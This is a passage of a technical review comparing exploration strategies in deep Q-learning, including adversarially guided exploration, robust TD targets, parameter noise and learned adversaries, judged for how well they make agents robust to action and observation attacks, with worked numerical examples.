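If two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9, AGE gives them weights of 1 and e ≈ 2.72 at ε = 1, so the agent takes the worse action with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.73. At ε = 0.1, the weights are 1 and e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. The agent then picks the worse action almost every time it explores, but it explores on only a tenth of its steps, so the overall probability is 0.10. The table compares these probabilities with those of the other two methods.

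| ε | ε-greedy | Max-Boltzmann, T = 1 | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

In a two-action task, AGE hardly ever picks the better action when it explores, so at the lower exploration rates it takes the worse action about twice as often as ε-greedy. AGE with a small ε therefore behaves almost exactly like ε-greedy with ε doubled, unless the two Q-values are very close. Behzadan and Hsu compared AGE with ε-greedy on CartPole, which has two actions, but did not include an ε-greedy agent at the doubled rate. Any advantage they found could come from the additional exploration.

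A third action brings out what is distinctive about AGE. For Q-values of 10, 9 and 5, the probabilities are:

| ε | AGE: action worth 10 | AGE: action worth 9 | AGE: action worth 5 | ε-greedy: action worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 0.02% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | about 0 | 10.0% | 3.3% |

At ε = 1, AGE picks the worst action in 97.6% of exploratory draws. At ε = 0.1, the agent would take the middle action about once in 2 × 10¹⁸ steps, so in practice it takes only the best or the worst action.

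Behavior at the very start of training is less extreme, even with ε at 1, because a new network's Q-values usually lie close together. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 gives the lower-valued one only a 52.5% chance of being chosen. Until the network has learned something, its ranking of actions is also arbitrary, so the lowest Q-value doesn't reliably mark the worst action. In Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole settings, learning begins after 1,000 steps.

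### Costly actions and costly states

The complaint about blanket perturbation concerned states, but AGE only compares actions within a single state. The agent explores with probability ε whether the possible loss from a mistake is 0.5 or 90. With two actions, the probability of taking the worse one is ε/2 when their Q-values are equal and approaches ε as the gap widens, so a larger possible loss can at most double that probability. With m actions, the probability of taking the worst one ranges from ε/m to ε.

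In the CartPole example, an AGE agent at ε = 0.1 takes the wrong push on 9.9% of steps when the pole is nearly upright and on 10.0% when it is about to fall. About 95% of the wrong pushes happen when the pole is nearly upright, as they did under blanket perturbation.

A rule would have to vary the exploration rate by state to meet the original complaint. Kos and Song did something similar on Pong when they timed their perturbations by the agent's value estimate. AGE could have this kind of effect indirectly, since a harmful exploratory action leads to a more precarious state and the agent may then spend more time in such states, but the formula doesn't control how much more.

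### Dependence on the scale of reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the task unchanged. It multiplies all the Q-values by the same constant and preserves their ranking, so an ε-greedy agent using the scaled Q-values explores exactly as before. AGE explores differently after the change because it depends on the size of the gaps between Q-values relative to ε.

If the programmer divides all rewards by 100, Q-values of 10 and 9 become 0.10 and 0.09. At ε = 1, the probability of the worse action drops from 73% to 50.2%, and at ε = 0.1 it drops from 10% to 5.2%, close to the ε-greedy figure. If the programmer multiplies the rewards by 10, the gap between the Q-values becomes 10, and at ε = 1 the agent takes the worse action almost every time. Groot Kormelink and colleagues gave 100 points for a kill in Bomberman and took away 300 for a death, which could easily produce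 gaps this large. An exploration rate that works in one game therefore may not work in another.

The scale of the Q-values also changes during training. In CartPole, they start near zero and can rise to about 99. As the agent learns to balance the pole, the gaps between the actions' Q-values in dangerous states grow while ε falls. Both changes make an exploratory draw more likely to pick the worst action.

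### Does every action get tried?

Behzadan and Hsu first describe an action's weight as a plain ratio, its gap from the best Q-value divided by the sum of the gaps for all actions. They then switch to exponentials in order, they write, to retain the "GLIE" property of ε-greedy. The letters stand for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, introduced the term for exploration that meets two conditions:

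- The agent tries each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
- In the limit, the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

They used these conditions to prove that SARSA finds the best policy when it stores its Q-values in a table. Q-learning needs only the first condition. Neither result covers neural networks, but a DQN also has a practical problem when the agent stops trying an action, because the network gets no new data about that action.

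Whether the first condition holds depends on the sum of the probabilities of taking the action on the first visit to the state, the second visit and so on. Singh and colleagues use a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, under which, with probability 1, the action is tried infinitely many times if the sum is infinite and finitely many times if it is finite.

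One schedule for ε-greedy sets the exploration rate on the nth visit to a state to c/n, with c between 0 and 1. With m actions, each has a probability of at least c/(mn). Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often in any state it keeps visiting. But the sum grows slowly, so with c = 0.5 and three actions, random exploration picks any given action only about 2.4 times, on average, in the first million visits.

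AGE passes the test when there are two actions. The lower-valued action always gets at least half of the exploratory draws, so its probability is at least c/(2n). The higher-valued action has a probability of at least 1 − c/n. The sum is therefore infinite for both actions, even if their ranking changes as the agent learns. The agent also becomes greedy in the limit, because the lower-valued action's probability is at most c/n.

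With three or more actions, AGE can fail. Suppose the Q-values in a state have settled, and consider an action that is neither the best nor the worst. Let d be the amount by which its Q-value exceeds the lowest. Its weight is exp(−d/ε) times the weight of the worst action, so the probability of taking it is less than

ε × exp(−d/ε) = (c/n) × exp(−dn/c).

Each further visit multiplies this bound by less than exp(−d/c), a fixed number below 1, so the sum over all visits is finite. The agent therefore tries the middling action only a finite number of times. For Q-values of 10, 9 and 5 and c = 0.5, it is expected to try that action fewer than 0.0002 times over infinitely many visits.

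### An action that AGE abandons

Behzadan and Hsu cite *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) for the exponential form. That paper begins by criticizing ordinary Boltzmann exploration. It studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms and there are no changing states. It shows that if the temperature only falls, the agent either keeps choosing poor arms too often or risks abandoning the best one.

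In their example, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and a better arm gives 1 a little more than half of the time and 0 otherwise. If the better arm gives 0 on the first try, the agent estimates its value as 0. A Boltzmann agent whose temperature falls quickly may then never try that arm again.

With only two arms, an AGE agent would try the best arm again, because it is now rated lowest. Now add a third arm that always gives a reward of −1. The best arm, rated at 0, then lies between the arm worth 0.5 and the arm worth −1. The estimates for those two arms are exact and will not change, so the settled-values argument applies. With ε = 0.5/n, the chance that the agent ever returns to the best arm is below 8%. It will keep exploring the worst arm instead. An ε-greedy agent with the same schedule eventually returns to the best arm.

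Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues attribute the problem to Boltzmann exploration ignoring the uncertainty of its estimates. They add random noise to each arm's estimate and reduce the noise as the agent tries that arm more often. AGE also ignores uncertainty, so it gives a low Q-value based on a single unlucky transition the same weight as one based on a thousand transitions.

A neural network might avoid this problem with tables of values because its weights are shared across states and actions. Updates for other states and actions can change a neglected estimate, perhaps enough to make it the highest or the lowest. But the change may not make the estimate more accurate.

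### Keeping the middle actions in play

Lowering the temperature more slowly is one way to restore infinite exploration. For ordinary Boltzmann exploration, Singh and colleagues let 1/T rise no faster than ln n/C, where n is the number of visits to the state and C is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) derives a similar limit for a temperature that changes once per episode. With Q-values of 10, 9 and 5, C is 5, so Singh and colleagues' limit on 1/T after 100 visits is 0.92. In AGE with ε = 0.5/n, 1/T is 200 after the same number of visits.

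Setting ε to C/ln n would satisfy the first condition, but it would keep the exploration rate high. For these three actions, the agent would still explore on 36% of steps after a million visits, nearly always by taking the worst action. In a task whose Q-values spanned a range of 99, ε wouldn't fall below 1 until about 10⁴³ visits.

A more practical fix, suggested here but untested, is to choose a fixed share u of the exploratory actions uniformly at random. Every action then has a probability of at least εu/m, and the proof for ε-greedy applies again. With u = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and the same three actions, the agent would take the middle action on 0.67% of steps and the worst action on 8.7%.

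Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) have already analysed a similar mixture with the opposite preference, in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*. Their Q-learning agent chooses an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise makes a Boltzmann draw that favours high-value actions, with separate schedules for the exploration rate and the temperature. They prove that the reward this agent loses while learning grows more slowly than the number of steps, however close the values of the best and second-best actions are. Their guarantee for Boltzmann exploration alone becomes nearly worthless when that gap is small. The proofs cover only Q-learning that stores its values in a table.

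Giving AGE a separate, fixed temperature would work too, but it would add another setting to tune. The plain ratio that Behzadan and Hsu replaced for the sake of GLIE would also work, as long as the settled Q-values are all different. For Q-values of 10, 9 and 5, the gaps are 0, 1 and 5, so the middle action gets a sixth of the exploratory draws and the worst gets five-sixths. These shares don't depend on ε or on the scale of reward. The ratio is undefined when all the Q-values are equal, so a program would need to draw uniformly in that case. Apart from this, the ratio does better on GLIE than the formula that replaced it.

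The difference also matters in runs of ordinary length. Behzadan and Hsu's settings for the CartPole agent specify 100,000 steps, with ε reaching 0.02 after the first 10,000. (They also list noise in the network's weights as the exploration method, so the AGE agent may have followed a different schedule.) If ε falls linearly from 1 and every state offers three actions worth 10, 9 and 5, an ε-greedy agent would explore the action worth 9 about 2,300 times during the run, while an AGE agent would explore it about 28 times, almost always in the first 5,000 steps. Tests on CartPole could not have shown this difference because it has only two actions.

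### What is adversarial about the exploration

The word "adversarial" in AGE refers to the choice of harmful actions. It has a different meaning in a method with a similar name, which Flet-Berliac, Ferret and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic*. An actor-critic agent has one network that chooses actions, the actor, and another that estimates values, the critic. Flet-Berliac and colleagues add a third network, the adversary, and train it to predict the actor's choices. The actor earns a bonus proportional to

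log π(a|s) − log π_adv(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the actor gives to the action and π_adv(a|s) is the probability that the adversary predicted. If the actor chooses an action with probability 0.5 and the adversary predicted 0.1, the difference is ln 5 ≈ 1.6.

This bonus encourages the actor to do something it has not done before, whether or not the action is harmful. Flet-Berliac and colleagues designed it for tasks where rewards are rare and an agent must search widely to find any. They steadily reduce the bonus during training so that the actor can settle on a good policy. Their method aims to improve exploration and does not attack the agent, so its results are not evidence about robustness.

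AGE is meant to improve robustness, but the algorithm that Behzadan and Hsu published computes the Q-values from the true state and then chooses an action. It doesn't perturb observations, so it has no perturbation size b or attack probability p.

Their description doesn't make clear how they meant AGE to be used. They write that it "reduces the number of perturbed observations required" for a given gain in robustness, which suggests that some perturbed observations remain, but they give no p or b for the agent they trained with AGE. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that they tested AGE with different perturbation probabilities, but those probabilities, from 0.2 to 1.0, come from their separate experiment on ordinary adversarial training.

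Used alone, AGE imitates an adversary whose attacks always succeed, as in Behzadan and Hsu's theoretical analysis. If such an adversary targets the worst action with attack probability p, the agent takes that action on a fraction p of its steps. When ε is small compared with the gaps between Q-values, an AGE agent takes the worst action on a fraction ε of its steps, without computing any perturbations. Setting ε = 0.02 therefore corresponds to an attack probability of 0.02, a tenth of the lowest attack probability in their CartPole experiment. The replay buffer stores the same kind of transitions as when an agent acts on a false observation but records the true state.

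If AGE supplements ordinary adversarial training, the buffer also receives false observations, and the agent takes harmful actions for two reasons. Any gain in robustness could then come from AGE or from the false observations, so a replication would need to train one agent with AGE alone and another with AGE plus perturbed observations at a stated p and b.

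## What practising harmful actions can and cannot teach a Q-network

Even without any observation attack, taking harmful actions could help an AGE agent by giving it practice at recovering from mistakes and perhaps by letting it learn the task in fewer steps.

### Learning to recover

A well-trained agent spends nearly all its time in states that its good choices lead to, so its replay buffer contains little else. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found that trained networks made poor decisions in states only slightly different from those they normally reach, even though nobody had picked those states to fool them. One forced action can therefore reduce the agent's reward far more than it needs to, because the agent plays badly afterwards.

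Suppose the correct push in CartPole has a value of 90, and the wrong push leads to a state from which perfect play would still earn 85. With γ = 0.99, the wrong push is worth 1 + 0.99 × 85 = 85.15, so the mistake lowers the return by about 5. If the agent has hardly trained near that state and drops the pole after ten more steps, it earns only about 10.5 in total, and the same mistake lowers the return by about 80. Practice at recovering from such states could prevent most of this extra loss.

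The reward an agent loses under attack is roughly the number of successful attacks times the average loss from each. Practising recovery reduces the average loss but not the number of successful attacks. It also helps only if the adversary leaves some observations unaltered, since an agent that receives another false observation right after its mistake can't identify the state it has to recover from.

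A low exploration rate also gives an agent little practice at recovering from several wrong actions in a row. At ε = 0.02, an AGE agent with two actions makes three wrong pushes in a row about once in 125,000 steps, and an ε-greedy agent does so about once in a million. An adversary that forces the wrong push with probability 0.2 produces such a run about once in 125 steps, so either agent would soon face states it had almost never seen in training.

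### Low-valued actions as a way to learn faster

*Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026) recommends harmful-looking actions in order to collect transitions with larger TD errors and so learn the task in fewer steps, not to improve robustness. Its method, CoAct TD learning, takes the action with the lowest Q-value with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. AGE would follow the same rule if its temperature fell to zero while its exploration rate stayed fixed, so the two methods nearly coincide when the gaps between Q-values are large compared with ε.

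The main theorem compares the lowest-valued action with an action chosen uniformly at random, averaging over the random weights that a network might start with. It has two assumptions:

- The lowest-valued action brings nearly the same immediate reward as a random one. The average difference is less than η.
- The highest Q-value changes little from one state to the next, whichever action the agent takes. The average change is less than ζ.

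Let D be the average Q-value in the state minus the lowest one. The theorem states that the expected TD error of the lowest-valued action exceeds that of a random action by more than

D − 2ζ − η.

The proof follows from the form of the TD error, r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a). Under the two assumptions, the reward and the next state's best value are about the same for every action, so differences in TD error come from the last term. The action with the lowest Q-value therefore has the largest TD error.

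For example, suppose a new network gives four actions the Q-values 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. None of them earns a reward, and each leads to a state whose best Q-value is 0.3. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.297 for all four, and the TD errors are −0.003, 0.197, 0.397 and 0.597. A random action has an average TD error of 0.297, while the lowest-valued action has a TD error of 0.597. The difference of 0.3 is exactly D. If the assumptions held only approximately, with ζ = 0.05 and η = 0.02, the theorem would still guarantee an advantage of more than 0.18, but with ζ = 0.15 it would not guarantee any advantage.

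A large TD error isn't valuable in itself, and in this example it shows only that a random starting estimate was too low. Correcting it is still useful because it changes which action the agent explores next. With a step size of 0.5, one update raises the lowest Q-value from −0.3 to about zero. The action rated −0.1 is then the lowest, so the agent tries it the next time it explores from this state. The rule therefore makes the agent try neglected actions in turn, which may explain part of any gain in speed.

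This rotation stops once an action's low value is accurate, because the agent then keeps choosing that action. Korkmaz notes that guaranteeing convergence requires every action to keep some probability of being chosen, and suggests adding noise to ensure this. The experiments added no such noise, on the grounds that training was already noisy enough.

### The chain and the Atari results

Korkmaz first tests the method on a chain of ten states with four actions in each. One action moves the agent a step along the chain, and another sends it back to the start. Only the last transition, from the end of the chain back to the beginning, gives a reward. The agent stores its Q-values in a table, and they start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1. After every 100 training steps, the agent plays 100 steps without exploring.

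CoAct reached the best policy sooner than ε-greedy at exploration rates from 0.15 to 0.25. It also beat an upper-confidence-bound method, which adds a bonus to the value of actions the agent has rarely tried. Mistakes in the chain only delay the agent, so the task tests its ability to find a distant reward, not to cope with danger.

AGE might not have done as well there, because it favours low values only weakly when the Q-values are close together. For four random starting values with typical spacing, AGE at ε = 0.2 would pick the lowest in about 39% of its exploratory draws, compared with 25% for uniform exploration and 100% for CoAct.

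The larger test used 26 Atari games and allowed only 100,000 interactions with each. Korkmaz trained Double DQN agents with prioritized replay, using five random seeds. The table gives human-normalized scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is human play.

| Position among the games | CoAct | ε-greedy | NoisyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 0.0145 | 0.0056 | 0.0102 |
| Median | 0.0927 | 0.0377 | 0.0457 |
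| 80th percentile | 0.3762 | 0.2942 | 0.1913 |

Korkmaz describes the result as a 248% improvement over ε-greedy, but CoAct's median score in the table is about 2.5 times that of ε-greedy, which is an increase of about 146%. At the 80th percentile, the increase is 28%. The difference in medians is many times the reported standard errors, which are at most 0.005. All the scores are low, though, and CoAct's median covers only 9% of the distance from random play to human play.

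CoAct also roughly doubled the scores of QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average. Consistent with the theorem, the median TD error during training was up to 25% larger than under ε-greedy. Korkmaz also shows results for four games with 200 million frames of training. CoAct learned faster in some of them and ended with a better policy in others.

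These experiments give some reason to expect that an agent can practise low-valued actions without slowing its early learning, but none of them included an adversary, so they provide no evidence about robustness.

### Early practice and late practice

Korkmaz's theorem requires Q-values that carry almost no information about reward, but AGE relies on the lowest Q-value to identify the most harmful action. Korkmaz proves that in a newly initialised network every action is equally likely to have the lowest Q-value, so AGE can't identify the most harmful action this way in such a network.

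The advantage in the theorem also disappears as the network improves. Accurate Q-values have an expected TD error of zero for every action, so harmful actions no longer produce larger errors on average. At that stage, AGE can identify harmful actions reliably, but this mechanism may no longer speed up learning.

In CartPole, the assumption about immediate reward holds however well the agent has learned the task, because every push earns a reward of 1. The assumption about the next state fails. If the pole is about to fall and the two pushes have values of 95 and 5, D is 45. The wrong push lowers the best available value from 95 to about 4, so ζ must be more than 90, and the theorem's bound is far below zero.

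The usual schedule for ε puts most of the practice early in training. In Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole settings, a linear fall in ε from 1 to 0.02 over the first 10,000 steps would produce about 5,100 exploratory steps, and the remaining 90,000 steps would add only 1,800. About 950 of the exploratory steps would come before the network's first update.

An agent meant to learn recovery might do better with the opposite order, using ordinary exploration until its Q-values are reasonably accurate and then switching to AGE. Nobody appears to have tried this. Behzadan and Hsu report steadier training with AGE than with ε-greedy on CartPole, but changing early exploration could have that effect even if the actions the agent chose had little to do with harm.

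### Why practice does not make the agent cautious

Besides recovering from mistakes, a robust agent might also avoid states where a mistake would be disastrous. AGE does not teach a Q-learning agent to do this, because the learning target does not depend on why the agent took an action. With tabular Q-values and suitable step sizes, AGE and ε-greedy therefore converge to the same values if both try every action in every state often enough.

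Suppose an agent must choose between two routes. Route A leads to a junction where going straight gives a reward of 10 and swerving gives −50. Route B always gives 8. There is no discounting and no other reward.

An AGE agent swerves often and learns that swerving is worth −50. But Q-learning values the junction by its best action, so route A is worth max(10, −50) = 10 and the agent prefers it to route B. More practice at swerving makes the −50 more accurate without changing the choice. If an adversary then forces a swerve on one visit in ten, route A pays

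0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

on average, half as much as route B.

Giving the worst action a weight of 0.1 in the target applies the same calculation in advance. Route A is then worth 4, so the agent chooses route B. The routes would be equal in value at a weight of 1/30, so even a small allowance for interference can change the decision when the worst outcome is bad enough.

The result also depends on which action the buffer records. Suppose an adversary overrides the agent at the junction one time in ten, but the buffer records the action that the agent intended. The disasters then lower the Q-value of going straight to 4, and ordinary Q-learning chooses route B. Under AGE, the agent itself decides to swerve, so the buffer records a swerve and the Q-value of going straight stays at 10.

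Exploration does affect the values that SARSA learns. At ε = 0.1, a SARSA agent with AGE swerves on 10% of its visits to the junction and values route A at 4. With ε-greedy, it swerves on 5% and values route A at 7. Both agents choose route B. But when ε falls to 0.02, the AGE agent values route A at 8.8 and goes back to it, so the caution disappears when exploration is reduced enough.

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, make this effect an explicit goal. Their agents look for the policy that is best given a fixed way of exploring, instead of the one that would be best if exploration stopped. Shani et al. show that finding this policy is equivalent to solving a modified version of the original task. Their agents outperformed counterparts that ignored their own exploration, in both discrete-action and continuous-action tasks. An agent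 that treated AGE's harmful actions in this way would have a reason to prefer route B.

### Targets that include the worst action

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, put the possibility of interference directly into the target. They assume that in the next state an adversary takes control with probability κ and chooses the action with the lowest Q-value. The target becomes

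r + γ[(1 − κ) max Q(s',a') + κ min Q(s',a')].

At κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. In the route example, κ = 0.1 gives the value of 4. The agent doesn't have to experience an attack during training, because the target includes an estimate of an attack's effect based on the agent's own Q-values.

Klima and colleagues prove that Q-values in a table converge to a single robust solution for any fixed κ, and to the ordinary optimum if κ shrinks to zero. The proof for fixed κ uses the fact that if no Q-value changes by more than some amount, then neither the highest, the lowest, nor a weighted average of the two can change by more than that amount. With γ below 1, each round of updates therefore shrinks the remaining error, as in ordinary Q-learning.

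The method was tested on two grid tasks, without discounting. In Cliff Walking, an agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. In Puddle World, two agents steer one robot around puddles, one controlling its vertical movement and the other its horizontal. Every move earns a reward of −1, and a step into the cliff or a puddle earns −100 and returns the agent or robot to the start.

In one experiment, Klima and colleagues trained agents for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then tested them against an adversary that forced the lowest-valued action with a probability between 0.001 and 0.2. They set κ to match this probability. In Puddle World, the modified Q-learning did better than the standard methods over the whole range. As κ rose, its paths ran further from the puddles. At 0.001, its path was as short as ordinary Q-learning's but left more room for error.

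The advantage was smaller in Cliff Walking, where SARSA and its variant Expected SARSA sometimes did equally well. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of safe paths in that task that lose little reward. With κ, the assumed attack probability, fixed at 0.1, the method still did better than the standard methods in most cases when the true probability was higher or lower.

This target could work well with AGE, though the combination is untested. The target depends on the lowest Q-value in the next state, which is hard to estimate when an agent seldom takes bad actions and so has little data on them. AGE would supply that data, and the min term would use the resulting estimate to update the values of earlier states.

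Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, reach a similar objective from game theory. An adversary takes control with probability α at each step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward against the worst such adversary. In a task with discrete actions, this leads to the same target as Klima and colleagues', with α in place of κ. (They also study an adversary that blends its action with the agent's, but a DQN has no action halfway between pushing left and pushing right.)

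Their experiments used simulated robots with continuous actions, so they could not find the minimum by searching a list of actions. Instead, they trained one network as the agent, another as the adversary, and a third to estimate the value of their combined actions. On Hopper, the best results came with α between 0.1 and 0.15. With α = 0.1, the method did better than ordinary training on most tasks, whether the test used changed masses, random actions or no disturbance.

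One of their experiments separates the effect of the objective from the effect of practice. They kept the robust objective but let the agent act alone while it gathered data, so it no longer experienced the adversary's actions. The improvement disappeared, and they conclude that this form of training needs both the robust objective and the harmful practice. As they describe it, the experiment did not include an agent trained with the adversary's actions and the ordinary objective, which would be the closest match to AGE.

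The adversary was also a useful source of exploration. Agents trained with its interference as their only exploration noise did better than the ordinary baseline, which used noise in the network's weights.

On InvertedPendulum, however, a pole-balancing task much like CartPole, the robust agent did worse than the ordinary one. Tessler and colleagues give two possible reasons. They had tuned the method on Hopper, and an adversary with too much control may prevent an agent from ever balancing the pole. In such a task, a target that puts too much weight on the worst action could make every state look nearly hopeless, leaving the agent little reason to prefer one push over another.

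### Sensitivity to altered observations

Klima et al. and Tessler et al. consider interference with an agent's actions. An attack on observations must first change which action the network chooses, and practising harmful actions does not necessarily make that harder.

In the earlier example, the agent's preference for pushing right is a weighted sum of four inputs, and the observation is (0.02, −0.10, 0.03, 0.12). The fourth input, the speed of the pole's tip, is four times the third, the pole's angle. If this is true of every state the agent reaches in training, the three sets of weights below give the same preference in each of those states, so the training data can't distinguish between them.

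| Weights on the four inputs | Preference for right | Smallest b that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0, 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.048 |
| 1, 2, 6, 3 | 0.36 | 0.030 |
| 1, 2, −22, 10 | 0.36 | 0.010 |

An FGSM adversary can shift the sum by b times the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs, because a perturbed observation doesn't have to keep the usual relation between the inputs. The total is 7.5 in the first row and 35 in the last, so the adversary needs a perturbation almost five times as large to fool the first network as to fool the last.

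Harmful actions could bring the agent to new states where the tip's speed is not four times the angle. The network's weights would then have to fit those states too. If the weights in the middle row are correct, the extra data would make the network in the last row less sensitive to perturbations and the network in the first row more sensitive. Practising harmful actions moves the network towards the correct values for true states, whether that makes it more or less sensitive.

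Behzadan and Hsu explain the benefit of ordinary adversarial training as data augmentation. The network trains on altered copies of its observations and learns to respond to them correctly, at least when the test uses the same kind of alteration. This explanation doesn't apply to AGE without observation attacks, because the network no longer trains on altered copies.

More accurate values for bad actions might even help an adversary that has access to the network and tries to make the agent take the worst action. The adversary could use the better estimates to choose more damaging targets, except in a task with only two actions.

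### Noise in the weights as a defence

Another way to explore is to change the network's weights randomly during training, which might also change how the network responds to perturbed observations. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, tested one such method, NoisyNet, as a defence. They expected the random changes to produce policies that generalise better, and they expected perturbations computed on a copy of the network to work less well on the noisy original.

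They trained two agents with ε-greedy and two with NoisyNet on each of three Atari games: Enduro, Assault and a game printed as "Blackout", presumably Breakout. The adversary used FGSM with a perturbation size of 1/255. After 200 million training iterations, they compared an adversary that had access to the network's weights with one that computed its perturbations on a replica.

The NoisyNet agents lost less performance than the ε-greedy agents in all three games against both adversaries, and their advantage was especially clear when the adversary used a replica. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the random weights make a perturbation less likely to transfer from one network to another, though they call this a preliminary interpretation.

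They also attacked the agents during training, with the aim of teaching them a policy of the adversary's choice. The attack works in three steps:

1. The adversary trains its own network on a reward that suits its purpose, which tells it which action it wants in each state.
2. It builds a replica of the agent's network and keeps training the replica on the transitions it observes.
3. At each step, it perturbs the next state so that, according to the replica, the target network gives its highest value to the action the adversary wants.

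The agent uses that false reading in its target, so the attack can corrupt the agent's learned values as well as its next action. The ε-greedy agents deteriorated in all three games. The NoisyNet agents deteriorated less, and on Assault the attack hardly affected them.

These results favour NoisyNet, while the 2017 comparison by the same two researchers favoured ε-greedy. The adversary that interfered with training knew the agent's current weights in 2017 but had only a replica in 2018, and noise should make a replica less accurate. This difference can't explain the whole disagreement, because NoisyNet also did better in 2018 against a test-time adversary that knew the weights. Chance could account for some of it, since there were no more than two agents per method and game, and the results appear only as curves.

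The noise may also have hidden the agents' weaknesses without removing them. If the network draws new weights after the adversary computes its perturbation, the perturbation is designed for weights that are no longer in use. An adversary that averaged its gradient over many draws of the noise might do much better. Behzadan and Munir do not describe such an attack.

Noise in the weights also makes the AGE experiment harder to interpret. Behzadan and Hsu list it among their CartPole settings, yet describe the agent they compare with AGE as using ε-greedy exploration. If the AGE agent alone had noisy weights, the noise could have produced some or all of the difference in resilience.

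## Training a second agent to seek dangerous states

AGE chooses harmful actions one at a time by comparing the Q-values in the current state, which reflect good play from the next step onwards. An action that does little harm by itself but sets up a disaster therefore has a fairly high Q-value, and AGE tends to pass over it.

Suppose an adversary controls a car near a wall for two consecutive steps. Braking hard lowers the agent's reward by 3 each time and leaves the car in its lane. Steering towards the wall lowers it by only 1, but steering the same way again causes a crash that lowers it by 20. Braking is the worst action if the agent drives well afterwards, so an adversary that always picks the worst action brakes twice, for a total loss of 6. An adversary that plans both steps steers towards the wall twice, for a total loss of 21.

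An adversary can learn such sequences through reinforcement learning, with the agent's losses as its reward. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), one network learned to control a simulated robot while another learned to apply forces that would thwart it. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) showed that an adversary could lure trained DQN and A3C agents to a chosen state over a series of steps. The attack relied on a model that predicted future frames and worked less well in games with many randomly moving enemies, where the predictions were less accurate.

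In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a DQN and a learned adversary together in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They point out that a single risky action may not endanger a car. In their demonstration, a trained adversary forced an ordinary DQN to drift right until it hit the wall. Random actions did not cause this crash, because it took many deliberate steps in the same direction.

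### Disagreement between estimates as a measure of risk

Pan and colleagues' network processes four colour frames through shared layers, then splits into ten branches, called heads, each of which gives its own Q-value for every action. In each update, a random draw determines how many times each transition counts for each head, so the heads learn from different samples of the same experience. Their Q-values tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.

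The variance of the heads' estimates serves as the measure of risk. With k heads, it is

Var(s,a) = (1/k) Σ (Qⁱ(s,a) − mean)²,

where Qⁱ is the estimate from head i. The agent subtracts this variance, multiplied by a risk weight λ, from its Q-value before choosing an action:

Q(s,a) − λ Var(s,a).

The adversary has its own network, which estimates future reward with the sign reversed, and it adds λ times the variance to this estimate. It therefore prefers actions whose effect is uncertain, unlike the agent, which prefers actions whose value the heads agree on.

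Suppose λ is 0.2 and three heads give one action the values 5, 5 and 5, and another the values 9, 6 and 3. The first action has a mean of 5 and no variance, so its adjusted value is 5. The second has a mean of 6 and a variance of (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, so its adjusted value is 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.8. The agent takes the first action, which is safer, although its mean is lower. If the adversary's heads gave the same values for its two actions, the adjusted values would be 5 and 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2, and it would take the second, more uncertain action.

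In the driving experiments, λ was 0.1. At that weight, the riskier action in the example has an adjusted value of 5.4, and the agent would take it. The agent would prefer the safer action if λ were above 1/6. The choice also depends on the scale of the rewards, because variance grows with the square of the Q-values. If all rewards were ten times as large, the adjusted values at λ = 0.1 would be 50 for the safer action and 0 for the riskier one, and the agent would choose the safer action.

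Variance between heads is also an imperfect measure of danger, because it mostly reflects uncertainty in the network's value estimates. Each head estimates an average, so with enough data their estimates can be close even for a risky action. If an action brings 20 half of the time and −10 otherwise, well-trained heads will all give it a value near 5, and the agent will subtract almost nothing for risk.

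The risk term's role in the finished agent is also unclear. During training, the agent picks one head at random for each episode and uses that head's estimates in place of the mean. Pan and colleagues write that the agent chooses actions by the mean at test time, and they don't mention subtracting the variance. The learning targets also use plain Q-values. If this description is complete, the risk term affects only the experience the agent gathers, and the finished agent would take the action with a mean of 6.

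### Taking turns at the wheel

The agent drives for ten steps, the adversary takes one, and the cycle repeats. During its step, the adversary has full control of the car and chooses from the same nine actions as the agent, which combine steering with accelerating or braking. It controls only one step in eleven, so any plan to crash the car has to span several of its turns, and the agent tries to correct the course between them.

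At each step, the agent receives a small reward that increases with the car's speed along the road and decreases if the car strays from the centre. If the car is stuck or damaged, the agent receives −2.5 instead.

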